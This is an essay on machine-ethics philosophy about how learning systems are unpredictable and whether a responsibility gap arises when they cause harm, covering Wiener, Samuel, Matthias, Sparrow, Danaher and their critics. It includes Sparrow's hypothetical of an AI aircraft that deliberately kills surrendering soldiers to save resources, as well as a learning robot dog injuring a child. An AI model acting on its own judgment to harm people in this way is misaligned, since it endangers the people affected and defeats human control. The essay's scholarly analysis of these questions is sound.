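# The Unpredictability of Learning Systems and the Ethical Governance of Autonomous Machines

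## What it means for a learning machine to be unpredictable

The governance of autonomous machines is the part of ethics and law that deals with machines that act without a person choosing each action. Many of these machines learn, so even their builders may not know beforehand what a machine will do. When one causes harm, it can be hard to say who should be held responsible.

Suppose a clinic has a robot that carries parcels between buildings. A receptionist tells it to take a box of medicine to the third floor of the building across the road, and nobody tells it how. Its battery is low, so it goes to a charging point first. The far entrance needs a pass, so it waits for someone who has one and follows them in. The receptionist asked for neither action. Each is a *sub-goal*, an aim that a system adopts as a step towards its assigned task.

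The robot is an *autonomous system*, meaning a machine that selects and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. This autonomy covers only how the robot does its task. It did not choose to deliver medicine, and some philosophers would reserve the word "autonomous" for a machine that could drop its task and take up another. The robot is also a *learning system* if its behaviour comes from training or experience rather than from instructions written by a programmer. A machine can have either property without the other. A lift that runs on hand-written rules is autonomous but does not learn, while a program that has learned to score X-rays for a doctor takes no action. The hard cases are machines with both properties. The robot waits beside locked doors because waiting there led to delivered parcels, in training or perhaps last month, and not because anyone wrote a rule telling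 it to wait.

### Three senses of "unpredictable"

People who call a learning robot unpredictable may mean that it behaves differently in identical runs, that its behaviour is fixed but nobody can work it out beforehand, or that it keeps changing as it learns in use. A remedy for one kind of unpredictability may not help with the others.

Variation between runs is the easiest kind of unpredictability to define. If the robot starts twice from the same spot, with the same battery level, memory and surroundings, and takes the ramp once and the lift once, it is *stochastic*. It contains a random step, so identical inputs can produce different behaviour. This step is usually deliberate. Large language models, for instance, commonly pick each next word by a weighted random draw. A *deterministic* machine has no random step, so the same complete starting state and inputs always produce the same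 behaviour. It follows some rule s(t+1) = f(s(t), x(t)), where s(t) is its complete state at step t and x(t) is its input. For a stochastic machine, the state and the input fix only the probabilities of the possible next states.

A deterministic machine is guaranteed to repeat its behavior only when its complete internal state and input are the same. If the light in the corridor changes slightly, the camera delivers a different input, and a deterministic robot may take another route. A program that draws "random" numbers from an ordinary software generator is also deterministic if the state includes the generator's starting number, called its seed. Two runs that look identical to a bystander can therefore differ without any real randomness in the machine.

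A machine's behaviour is *predictable* to a person who, with given knowledge and effort, can forecast it before the event. Predictability therefore depends on the person as well as the machine, whereas determinism depends on the machine alone, so a deterministic machine can still be unpredictable. One example is the checkers program that Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, wrote in the 1950s. *Some Studies In Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described how it learned by rote and by generalization. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, the journalist Burck (1964) explained that the first routine stored past positions and their outcomes, and the second improved the way the program appraised positions. Burck put the number of possible choices in a game at 10^40, which the fastest computer would have needed longer than the age of the universe to search. The program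 therefore looked only some way ahead and evaluated the positions it found by rules of thumb. This procedure needs no random step, and Samuel could have worked out each move by hand given enough time, but he could not do so during a game, and the program consistently beat him.

The one dependable way to forecast a deterministic program is to run a copy on the same inputs first. This works for checkers if the opponent's moves are already known, but much less well for the parcel robot, whose inputs include a corridor nobody has seen yet. Small errors in estimating those inputs can also grow. For example, one simple rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. The rule involves no chance, but each step doubles any error in the starting value, so someone who knows the start to one part in a billion knows nothing useful about the value thirty steps later. Few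 robots are this sensitive to error, but the example shows that determinism alone does not make a system predictable.

In deep learning, training adjusts numerical weights on a very large number of simple units arranged in layers. *The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma*, a post on the Blog of the APA, says that the system's working logic lies in these trained layers, not in the code a programmer wrote. Engineers have physical access to the machine and can copy its memory, but they cannot work out the system's reasons from the numbers, so they have to probe it with unusual inputs, such as blank images, and guess. The post calls this *epistemic opacity* and distinguishes it from inaccessibility, such as that of an object too far away for any telescope to detect.

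A machine can also be unpredictable because of *learning after release*, continued change in its behaviour once it is in use. A robot that passed its tests in March has, by June, adjusted to three months of doors and lifts, so those tests may no longer describe it. This can happen even if the robot was deterministic at every step and its makers understood the March version perfectly. The Blog of the APA warns that networks can "drift" into configurations that nobody can analyse, as each round of training reworks the results of earlier rounds, but that can all happen before release. If the manufacturer then freezes the weights, the machine is still hard to interpret, but it stops learning and earlier tests still describe it.

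Random events can still be forecast in aggregate. A guess at one throw of a fair die has a one in six chance of being right. Over 6,000 throws, the expected number of sixes is 1,000, with a standard deviation of √(6,000 × 1/6 × 5/6), or about 29, so the count will fall between 943 and 1,057 in roughly 95 of every 100 such series. Similarly, a manufacturer who knew that one delivery in ten thousand ended in a collision could estimate how many collisions to expect in a year and set money aside for them, even without knowing which deliveries would be affected.

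That calculation assumes that the throws are independent and that the odds stay the same. Both assumptions can fail for robots. A thousand robots running the same software may all misread the same new type of door in the same week, so their errors are not independent. Learning after release also changes the odds of an error.

### Control and knowledge

These distinctions matter for deciding when blame is fair. Aristotle held that force and ignorance can make an act involuntary, and philosophers now usually state this idea as two conditions for responsibility. Under the *control condition*, a person is responsible for an outcome only if they had suitable control over it. Under the *knowledge condition*, they are responsible only if they knew, or should have known, what might happen.

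A driver who has a first seizure without warning and hits a pedestrian fails the control condition. A driver whose doctor had warned him of seizures also lacks control when he crashes, but he had control when he chose to drive, and most people would blame him for that choice. The knowledge condition works similarly. A nurse who injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled vial controls her actions but does not know that the drug is wrong. If the label was correct and she never read it, her ignorance is no excuse, because she should have known. So an inquiry into either condition can include earlier choices.

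Suppose the robot holds a fire door open while it waits for the lift, and a fire breaks out and fills the stairwell with smoke. The receptionist sent the robot, but she did not choose the door and may have had no way to stop it. The manufacturer trained the robot but never saw this building. If the robot's behaviour varies between runs, a manufacturer who knows the odds knows what might happen, which is all the knowledge condition requires. If the behaviour was fixed but nobody had worked it out, the dispute is about how much testing a careful maker would have done. Learning after release also puts control in doubt, because the machine changes while it is in use at a clinic that may not understand it, far from the engineers who do. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can leave nobody who meets the conditions.

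### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

Long before that, two men who knew the early machines well had argued over the underlying question in the journal *Science*. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected two beliefs he attributed to "the man in the street": that a machine yields only what somebody has put into it, and that people can therefore interfere with it whenever they like. He credited machines with originality. Mendon-Plasek, in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, finds that researchers in pattern recognition in the early 1950s often justified machine learning by its perceived capacity for originality.

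Wiener's evidence came from checkers programs. The simplest kind of game program gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, scores each legal move, and plays the one with the highest total. Opponents find its play rigid. A learning program periodically reviews its past games, searches for the weights that best fit the games won as opposed to those lost or drawn, and then plays with the new weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs were markedly better at checkers than their programmers. The programmers still chose the factors, but the programs set the weights, which Wiener counted as original along with the tactics.

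Wiener allowed that people may be able to comprehend the elements of any machine's behaviour "sooner or later", but he argued that understanding prevents nothing if it arrives after the machine has finished its task. An off switch is not enough either, because someone who cannot follow a fast machine may not know when to turn it off until it is too late. Wiener compared this operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel what position his body is in. In his industrial example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In his military example, a machine trained on war games might win on points while failing to save the country. He concluded that if people cannot interfere once the machine has started, they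 need to be certain beforehand that the aim they give it is the one they actually have, and not "a colorful imitation" of it.

Samuel, who had written the IBM checkers program, replied in September. In the text preserved in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he writes that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will and that, "Wiener to the contrary", nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. In the passages in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argues that, apart from the occasional malfunction, a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer". These subsidiary intentions are very nearly what the field now calls sub-goals. Samuel saw that a machine could adopt steps nobody had listed for it, but he attributed them all to the programmer. He wrote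 that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as the machine.

Burck reported that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, held that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer, since genes supply the first program and life supplies the inputs. If they were right, determinism cannot separate people from machines, and Samuel needed another reason to attribute all the intentions to people.

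Samuel and Wiener were largely addressing different questions. Samuel was writing about where a machine's behaviour comes from, and Wiener about who can foresee it in time to act, so both can be right. The Logic Theory Program, which Newell and Simon wrote with J. C. Shaw, worked from axioms and rules that people had supplied, yet it found a proof those people hadn't known, of a theorem in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, that was shorter than the one in the book. Wiener's bottle factory also does exactly what its owner asked. In a 1949 draft for *The New York Times*, which Pessimists Archive quotes, Wiener had already described the danger as one of machines doing what people ask instead of what they ought to ask, a description Samuel could have fully accepted.

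Their real disagreement is over "intentions". Samuel specified the rule for revising the weights but not the resulting weights, which he had no quick way to find except by letting the program play. Calling those weights his intention because he intended the rule is like saying that anyone who accepts a set of axioms intends every theorem that follows from them. It seems more accurate to say that Samuel was the source of the program's play but did not intend its particular moves. Whether being the source is enough for responsibility is a separate question, and his reply does not argue that it is.

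Samuel's later explanations support Wiener more than Samuel seems to have noticed. He told Burck that the program won through memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a man years. Samuel offered this as proof that the computer was not superior in kind, but the comparison also puts figures on Wiener's premise about time. Samuel expected programs that would rewrite their own rules, and even change how they rewrote them, but insisted that people would have to show them how and would need ever greater understanding to do so. He admitted one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of its makers. He thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night.

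This part of Samuel's case has held up poorly. Burck's article mentions the Perceptron, psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's device that learned to recognize letters by strengthening its own connections after successful responses. Today's deep-learning networks descend from it. They are far from faithful copies of a brain, and engineers got them to work without first gaining the understanding Samuel thought necessary. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist quoted in Blog of the APA, has met many users who say such systems work well "and we don't know why".

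Samuel did not change his mind. In comments written for the mathematician P. R. Masani on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and accused those who shared his outlook of "flaying the computer for man's failings". The second remark implies that if a machine does harm, some person is responsible for the failure. Wiener might well have agreed, and then asked what that person could have known and done in time to prevent the harm.

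Neither man settled the matter, and three questions remain. Does the ability to learn and choose sub-goals make a machine non-deterministic, or only hard to predict? Can people still fairly be held responsible for harm they did not foresee and had no time to stop? And what should ethical frameworks require of the people who build and deploy such machines?

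## The view that no one can fairly be held responsible

Some philosophers argue that nobody deserves blame for certain harms caused by machines, because no person had enough control or knowledge to answer for them. They call this a *responsibility gap*. A court could still make somebody pay, but on this view it would be treating that person unfairly.

### Matthias and the operating manual

Matthias, who named the gap in *The responsibility gap*, argues that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control means knowing the relevant facts, deciding freely and having real alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine has that control as long as the machine works as the manufacturer specified, and she accepts responsibility by switching it on. If the machine departs from the specification, responsibility goes back to the manufacturer.

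The manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the operating manual. The manual sets out how the machine will react to each thing the operator does, so she can use the machine to carry out her own decisions. It need not be a written document. Everyone knows how a candle burns, so a man who burns down his house with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

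Matthias accepts that some accidents with ordinary machines are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole, society absorbs the loss. He claims that learning machines produce a growing class of such cases, because they prevent the manual from transferring responsibility as it is supposed to.

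His clearest example is a lift. Some high-rise buildings have lifts that use neural networks and *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries out actions and changes its own settings according to the results, to adapt to how people move around and cut waiting times. Suppose one of these lifts leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its settings to suit this building, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented the wait. The company may even have a mathematical proof that the lift's performance will approach the best possible average, but it can't use that proof to predict any single journey. The building's owner can read in the manual that the lift learns, but not what it will have learned by a given day.

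Matthias thinks the obvious remedy, to stop the system learning once it is installed, would defeat the lift's purpose. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, a good system will start leaving idle lifts there, and it will have to stop doing so when the conference ends. It discovers such patterns by trial and error, so it cannot work without making some errors, however careful the programmer is.

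He makes a similar point with AIBO, Sony's robot dog. An advanced version might learn that galloping saves its battery, start galloping, and run into a small child. Galloping is a sub-goal that neither Sony nor the child's parents chose.

Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* lifts of this kind if the manual does not properly warn of their dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. Much of the later dispute is about whether it really is a different point.

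### From programmer to environment

Matthias ranks programming techniques by how much control the programmer gives up, to show that the loss of control is not due to bad engineering. In a conventional program, she writes every statement, can inspect all the code, and is to blame for every error. In a symbolic expert system, she writes facts and rules in a logical language, and the software searches for conclusions in an order she may not know. She has lost control over how the program runs, but she can still read and correct the stored rules, so Matthias sees no big problem yet.

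A neural network has no stored rules to read, so anyone who wants to know what it has learned has to test it. With reinforcement learning, the system keeps learning while it is in use, so the test results go out of date.

Genetic algorithms breed solutions. To find a way through a maze, for instance, the programmer starts with random strings of "left" and "right", discards those that hit walls, and recombines the successful ones. She still decides what the symbols mean, but she loses that control in genetic programming, where the process produces a program. If that program is an agent that moves around out of her sight, she may not learn of a fault until long afterwards.

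Matthias concludes that the programmer hands part of her control to the environment. In his example of a lift that learns from use, the passengers shape its behaviour along with the engineers, and no one controls the passengers. The argument is convincing for systems that learn after release, but less so for a network whose weights are fixed at release.

Matthias's argument does not depend on chance. He sets aside the philosophical debate about determinism because, he argues, society faces the same practical problem of assigning responsibility whichever side is right. His argument would apply to a lift with no random step in it if nobody could foresee what the lift would do.

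He also rejects a statistical answer. Even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, he writes, this is no guarantee against errors and "therefore not a useful answer to the responsibility question". He gives no further argument, and his case here is weak. The manufacturer can know from an error rate that some executives will be stranded, which is enough for the knowledge condition, even without knowing which ones or how to prevent it.

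Matthias has not moderated his view. In 2023 he told The Irish Times (*This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*) that the gap was widening into a "responsibility abyss", though he also said societies had already accepted much larger failures of responsibility in business and finance.

### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argues by elimination. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI detects that the soldiers want to surrender but has reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom to charge when an AI does it.

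The programmers are at fault if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target. In that case, whoever sends it into battle takes on the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

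Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell misses its target. Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that are merely unreliable, which he thinks include the autonomous weapons of 2007. He thinks it fails once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence but do not determine what the machine does.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that a responsible agent must be open to punishment, and that punishment requires suffering that people would take seriously. An army that punished the wrong machine would then have to owe it something. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard. If one did, its death would matter as much as a human soldier's, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

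Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers. These children make enough of their own decisions that their officers do not fully control them, but the children understand too little to deserve punishment for what they do.

His conclusion that using such weapons is wrong also depends on the premise that, in a just war, somebody must be able to take responsibility for each death. Otherwise, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". He accepts that accidents will sometimes violate this rule, but objects to a weapon that *typically* leaves nobody responsible. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons make related arguments.

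Sparrow relies on a stronger kind of autonomy than Matthias does. He denies that unpredictability alone amounts to autonomy, admits that the sense in which a machine "could" choose otherwise remains "somewhat mysterious", and takes no position on whether any real weapon has this stronger autonomy. If a weapon lacks it, the officer is responsible, as with artillery. The parcel robot that holds a fire door open seems more like the stray shell than the child soldier, so Sparrow's argument does little to clear its makers of responsibility.

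### Punishment, explanation and other things that can go missing

Compensation is easier to arrange than punishment. The legal scholar John Danaher points out in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that a victim who has to prove fault may get nothing if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the injury. Lawmakers can fix this with *strict liability*, a duty to compensate for harm without proof of fault, or with a public insurance fund. On the *retributive* view, however, people should be punished only as much as they deserve, and Danaher takes deserving punishment to require intention, recklessness or gross negligence.

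He predicts that people will want to punish somebody anyway. He cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's rules, even when doing so leaves them worse off, and others in which people who say they favour deterrence base punishment on what the offender deserves. As robots do more work, they will cause more harm. But they lack the mental capacities that blame requires, and their makers may neither have intended the harm nor have been reckless about it. Any remaining blame is divided among the many members of a large team. The result is a *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish somebody but no one deserves to be punished.

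People might blame the robot. In a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds, participants held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. Danaher is not reassured by this, because whether a robot explains itself has nothing to do with whether it deserves punishment, and a company could design its robots to attract blame that belongs to the company.

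He also considers making senior managers answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops. This might work, but he cites the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Allies executed for his soldiers' crimes though he allegedly did not know about them.

A strict retributivist could reply that if nobody deserves punishment, then nobody is escaping it and there is no gap. Danaher agrees about desert, but he worries that frustrated people will find scapegoats or lose faith in the law. The psychological evidence supports that worry, but it doesn't show that the makers are blameless. To argue that they are, Danaher adapts the arguments of Matthias and Sparrow. He also told The Irish Times that gaps might sometimes be good, for instance when doctors must decide who gets a ventilator and any choice would leave a moral stain.

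Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias and Sparrow described only one of at least four gaps.

| Gap | What goes missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody whose intention, knowledge or control makes them blameworthy | An avoidable crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
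| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to each other | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their decisions to the public | A welfare agency whose private contractor can't or won't explain its software's mistakes |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, with the ability and will to fulfil it | A manager who looks only at the technical benefits of a product |

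They call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" for treating the culpability gap as new and intractable. They think it is neither, since companies and bureaucracies created such gaps long before machines could learn. The survey article *Responsibility Gaps* gives the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, where nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault.

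According to the survey, the four gaps should also be treated separately because they need different remedies. Software that explains its output might help an official justify a decision and still leave nobody to blame when the decision does harm. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich offers a more precise test for the blame gap. A gap exists if something with only minimal agency does an act, nobody is responsible for the act, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. This explains why an executive stranded in a lift seems to be owed an answer and a flood victim does not. A human lift attendant who left the executive there for half an hour would have had to answer for it.

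Recent writers have extended the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) says that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over an agent, and that it could therefore commit a crime for which no one is responsible. But Matthias did not require complete control for responsibility, and no one has complete control over a dog or a lorry either. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the harder case of an agent that has no identifiable owner or operator and might keep running for a long time.

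### The Accountability Horizon

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) try to formalize the responsibility gap as a theorem about *human-agent collectives*, groups of people and AI agents that influence one another. In one example, a diagnostic model passes its results to a treatment recommender, the recommender advises a physician, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic model. The theorem applies only to collectives with loops like this one that include both people and machines.

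Each machine has two scores between 0 and 1. *Executive autonomy* is the probability that it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and *epistemic autonomy* measures how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Multiply the two for each machine in a loop, and call the lowest product *a*. Tibebu and Shemtaga then divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, subject to four axioms:

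- **Attributability:** an agent has a share only if its action made a difference to the outcome.
- **Foreseeability bound:** an agent's share is no larger than the probability with which it could have predicted the outcome, given what it did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one agent's share reaches some fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

If only the *n* agents in the smallest loop can affect an outcome, then by attributability nobody outside the loop has a share of responsibility for it. Each agent in the loop depends on machines that it can't fully predict, and Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no agent can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. The foreseeability bound then limits each share to 1 − *a*, so the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, the threshold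 that Tibebu and Shemtaga call the Accountability Horizon. The contradiction doesn't depend on non-vacuity.

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. The value of *a* is 0.175 in the medical example, far below the threshold, and 0.621 in a second example, a group of trading programs. If the second value rose to 0.7, the three agents could carry at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the responsibility, and the remaining tenth would belong to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga chose these scores for illustration. They also generated 3,000 random collectives and found the threshold at the value the formula gives. They acknowledge that this tests only the model's internal consistency.

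The conclusion depends heavily on the foreseeability bound, which is much stricter than the ordinary knowledge condition. Suppose a man decides to roll a die and shoot a stranger if it shows a six, and it does. He could predict the death with a probability of only one in six, so under this bound his share of the responsibility can't exceed a sixth. Nobody else contributed, so at least five-sixths belongs to no one. Most people would hold him fully responsible. The case involves no AI and no loop, so the axioms can produce a gap even without autonomous machines. Tibebu and Shemtaga rule out such cases below the threshold only by assuming that the agents' powers of prediction add up to at least 1.

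The limit of 1 − *a* is also doubtful. It comes from a measure of how much an agent's information reveals about the outcome, but a person with no inside information can still forecast a common event. If the trading programs push prices down nine days in ten, a trader who can't see into any of them can put the probability of a fall at 0.9.

Relaxing the other axioms also changes the result. If the shares need only add up to a smaller number *g*, the threshold rises to 1 − *g*/*n*. If attributability requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears. They suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions instead of individuals, so that people would still be jointly answerable for the harm.

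### What an opponent has to deny

Matthias's argument depends on the premise that responsibility for a harm requires control over the particular act that caused it. The earlier decision to build or release the machine might be enough, as the decision to drive was for the man whose doctor had warned him of seizures. If so, the lift's manufacturer can't escape responsibility by pointing out that it never foresaw that wait. An opponent can also argue that error rates matter, since a manufacturer who knows the rate has accepted that risk on other people's behalf. Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility*, claiming that AI brings an abundance of responsibility.

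An opponent of Sparrow can deny that a machine's choice frees the officer who sent it from responsibility. Denying Sparrow's premise about just war would leave the responsibility gap in place and remove only his reason for thinking the weapon wrong. An opponent of Danaher has to show that releasing an unpredictable robot can itself be reckless or grossly negligent. Danaher thinks it would be unfair to judge the release that way if the robot's behaviour was truly beyond what its designers could reasonably expect. An opponent of the theorem need only reject the foreseeability bound.

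One could also accept everything Matthias says about control and refuse to use the machines. He considers this unrealistic, because traffic control, medical diagnosis and planetary exploration are too complex for programs that people can fully check. He also rejects human supervision as a solution. One of his examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If a pathologist were there to check its results, nobody would need the system.

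## The view that the people who build and release the machine remain responsible

Many philosophers deny that learning machines create a responsibility gap. They accept that nobody may be able to foresee or stop what such a machine does at a given moment, but they argue that the decisions to build and release it can make people responsible for the harm that follows.

### Answering for a known risk

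*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, holds people responsible for a harm if they helped to cause it, could weigh the options and decide, and met the knowledge condition. According to the chapter, Matthias and Sparrow add that people must still have control once events are under way.

The chapter rejects this addition, because a driver who knows he has epilepsy is responsible if he injures a cyclist during a seizure, even though he has lost control of the car. The chapter says the same of a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and of the owner of a self-driving car. Neither can predict when or where an accident will happen, but both know, or ought to know, what kinds of accident to expect. The chapter also uses Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. If a child soldier kills civilians, people may well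 excuse the child, but they will probably blame the officer who gave him the gun.

The chapter names the user as the most obvious person to hold responsible. Its argument applies at least as well to the manufacturer, who usually knows far more about how often the machine fails.

Suppose a company has 5,000 parcel robots, each making 8,000 trips a year, and one trip in 100,000 seriously injures someone. That is 40 million trips and an expected 400 serious injuries a year. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about √400, or 20, so the company can be practically certain of several hundred injuries a year, and the total will fall between about 360 and 440 in roughly 95 years out of 100. The best forecast for any single trip is still that nothing will go wrong, and a clinic with one robot has about a one in thirteen chance of a serious accident in a given year.

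The company also has some control over how many people its robots injure. Suppose an extra sensor costs £500, lasts five years and halves the failure rate. Fitting one to every robot would cost £2.5 million and prevent about 1,000 serious injuries over the five years, at £2,500 each. A company that leaves the sensors out has decided to let about 1,000 more people get seriously hurt, even though nobody could ever say which people the sensors would have protected.

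This argument from risk requires only that the company knows errors will happen, so Matthias's remark that a success rate is no guarantee against errors does not defeat it. The same remark would also seem to excuse the driver with epilepsy, who knew only that a seizure might happen.

However, knowing about a risk isn't always enough to make someone responsible for the result. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, point out that a careful holidaymaker who knows he might be mugged is not responsible if it happens. His case differs from releasing a machine, because he endangers only himself and the mugger makes his own choice. But a careful driver also knows that he might kill someone, and most of us don't blame him if he does so despite his care. Knowing the risk makes him answerable for the decision to take it, but whether he deserves blame depends on whether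 that decision was justified.

Error rates can even support the opposite conclusion. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke describe a proposal by Hindriks and Veluwenkamp that if a machine's risk is low enough for society to tolerate, the harms it still causes are accidents for which nobody is responsible. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than his colleagues is no less responsible for a wrong he does commit. That is true, but Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would presumably deny that the machine's rare error is a wrong that anyone committed.

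### Choices about design and practice

Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that if a responsibility gap ever appears, human choices will have produced it. She thinks Matthias and Sparrow see technical progress as a fixed sequence that ends in useful machines that are fully autonomous and impossible to understand. Research on the history and sociology of technology suggests instead that funders, regulators, manufacturers, journalists and the public push a design in different directions, and that the result depends on who prevails. As an example of a different direction, Johnson cites a 2012 US Department of Defense report that put less emphasis on robots' autonomy and more on robots that support human decisions.

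Johnson also argues that a society could decide to use machines that nobody can understand or control and still hold people accountable for what the machines do. She understands accountability as a relationship in which one party owes another an explanation and may face consequences. Law, professional codes and custom set the expectations on both sides, and the machine's design does not determine them. Engineers already answer to the public in this way, and after an accident with several causes, investigators can ask each contributor about their own part. Johnson admits that people might one day accept machines for which nobody answers, but she sees good reasons not to, since holding people responsible keeps pressure on developers to make their machines safe.

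Matthias could agree that a society can assign responsibility however it likes. He objects that some assignments would be unfair, and a society can't make a practice fair just by adopting it. Johnson's point about design is harder for him to answer. The lift in his example learns from its passengers because somebody wanted shorter average waits, and a lift with fixed rules might have given longer but more predictable ones. Matthias says that fixing the rules would defeat the lift's purpose, but people chose that purpose and accepted some unpredictability to achieve it.

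### Whose goals the machine pursues

Elena Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, accepts that a machine might set its own sub-goals, but argues that these would still serve higher-level goals that people set when they designed it. An animal's behaviour can serve its own survival and reproduction, but an artificial system exists to solve somebody's problem. Popa thinks a gap in responsibility seems to appear only when philosophers study the machine's operations and ignore those human goals.

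Popa tests this on a version of Matthias's robot dog, a toy that learns to run around the flat and injures a child. The designers wanted to entertain children, and running around may well do that. She therefore also asks whether the machine undermined other norms that its designers should have respected. It did, because entertaining a child should not compromise the child's safety.

Another of her examples is software that monitors a user's mental health. In uncertain cases, it overestimates the risk of self-harm, which makes sense only because its designers want people to seek help. If the software wrongly classifies a user as recovered and the user falls ill again, Popa would trace responsibility to the designers, and perhaps also to the clinicians who thought the software suitable for this patient and the institutions that approved it.

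Popa's argument resembles Samuel's claim that a machine's subsidiary intentions derive from its programmer's, but it does not require the designers to have intended each step. It helps identify whom to question, but does less to show that they are to blame. Someone who asks a courier to hurry gives the courier a goal but isn't to blame for every shortcut the courier takes. Unlike a machine, the courier can take the blame himself, but a machine's inability to do so does not by itself shift the blame to its designers.

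Popa also agrees with Matthias that people should not be blamed for what they did not fully control. She says that if a Mars rover falls into a hole, its designers may not have anticipated this and should allow for such falls in the next design. That is sensible, but it does not settle who is to blame for the first fall.

### Whether a gap would matter

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks when responsibility gaps could arise, without denying that they exist. Suppose an engineer sends out a highly autonomous vehicle without trying to find or reduce its risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted what it would do, but she is plainly responsible because she was negligent. She would also be responsible if she knew the risk was high or wanted somebody to get hurt. So a gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and Königs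 challenges those who believe in gaps to describe such a case.

They can point to the 400 injuries in the example above, if the company had already taken every reasonable precaution. But that argument applies to far fewer cases than "the machine learned it by itself".

Königs then argues that any remaining gaps would be fairly harmless. One worry is that people who escape blame will stop trying to prevent harm. He replies that careless people don't escape blame, so people still have a reason to take care. This reply seems to hold only up to the accepted standard of care. A company that already meets it has less reason to look for a better sensor that nobody yet expects it to fit. Königs leaves room for a partial remedy, because he distinguishes blame from a moral duty to compensate and doubts that only blameworthy people can have that duty.

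The other worry, which Sparrow raises, is that killing enemies when nobody is responsible for their deaths treats them like vermin. Königs answers that an army can spare civilians, keep harm proportionate and use the least harmful means even if nobody is responsible for what its weapons do. It can also show respect in other ways, such as monuments or a minute's silence. The Cambridge chapter similarly suggests that a funeral can affirm a dead soldier's worth. These gestures acknowledge the death, but they don't give the soldier's family anyone to ask why the weapon fired.

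Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is partly about how to define a gap. Königs defines it as an absence of responsibility caused by a machine's autonomy, whether or not anyone wants somebody to be held responsible. He notes that if the definition also required that somebody *ought* to be responsible, he would say that gaps do not exist.

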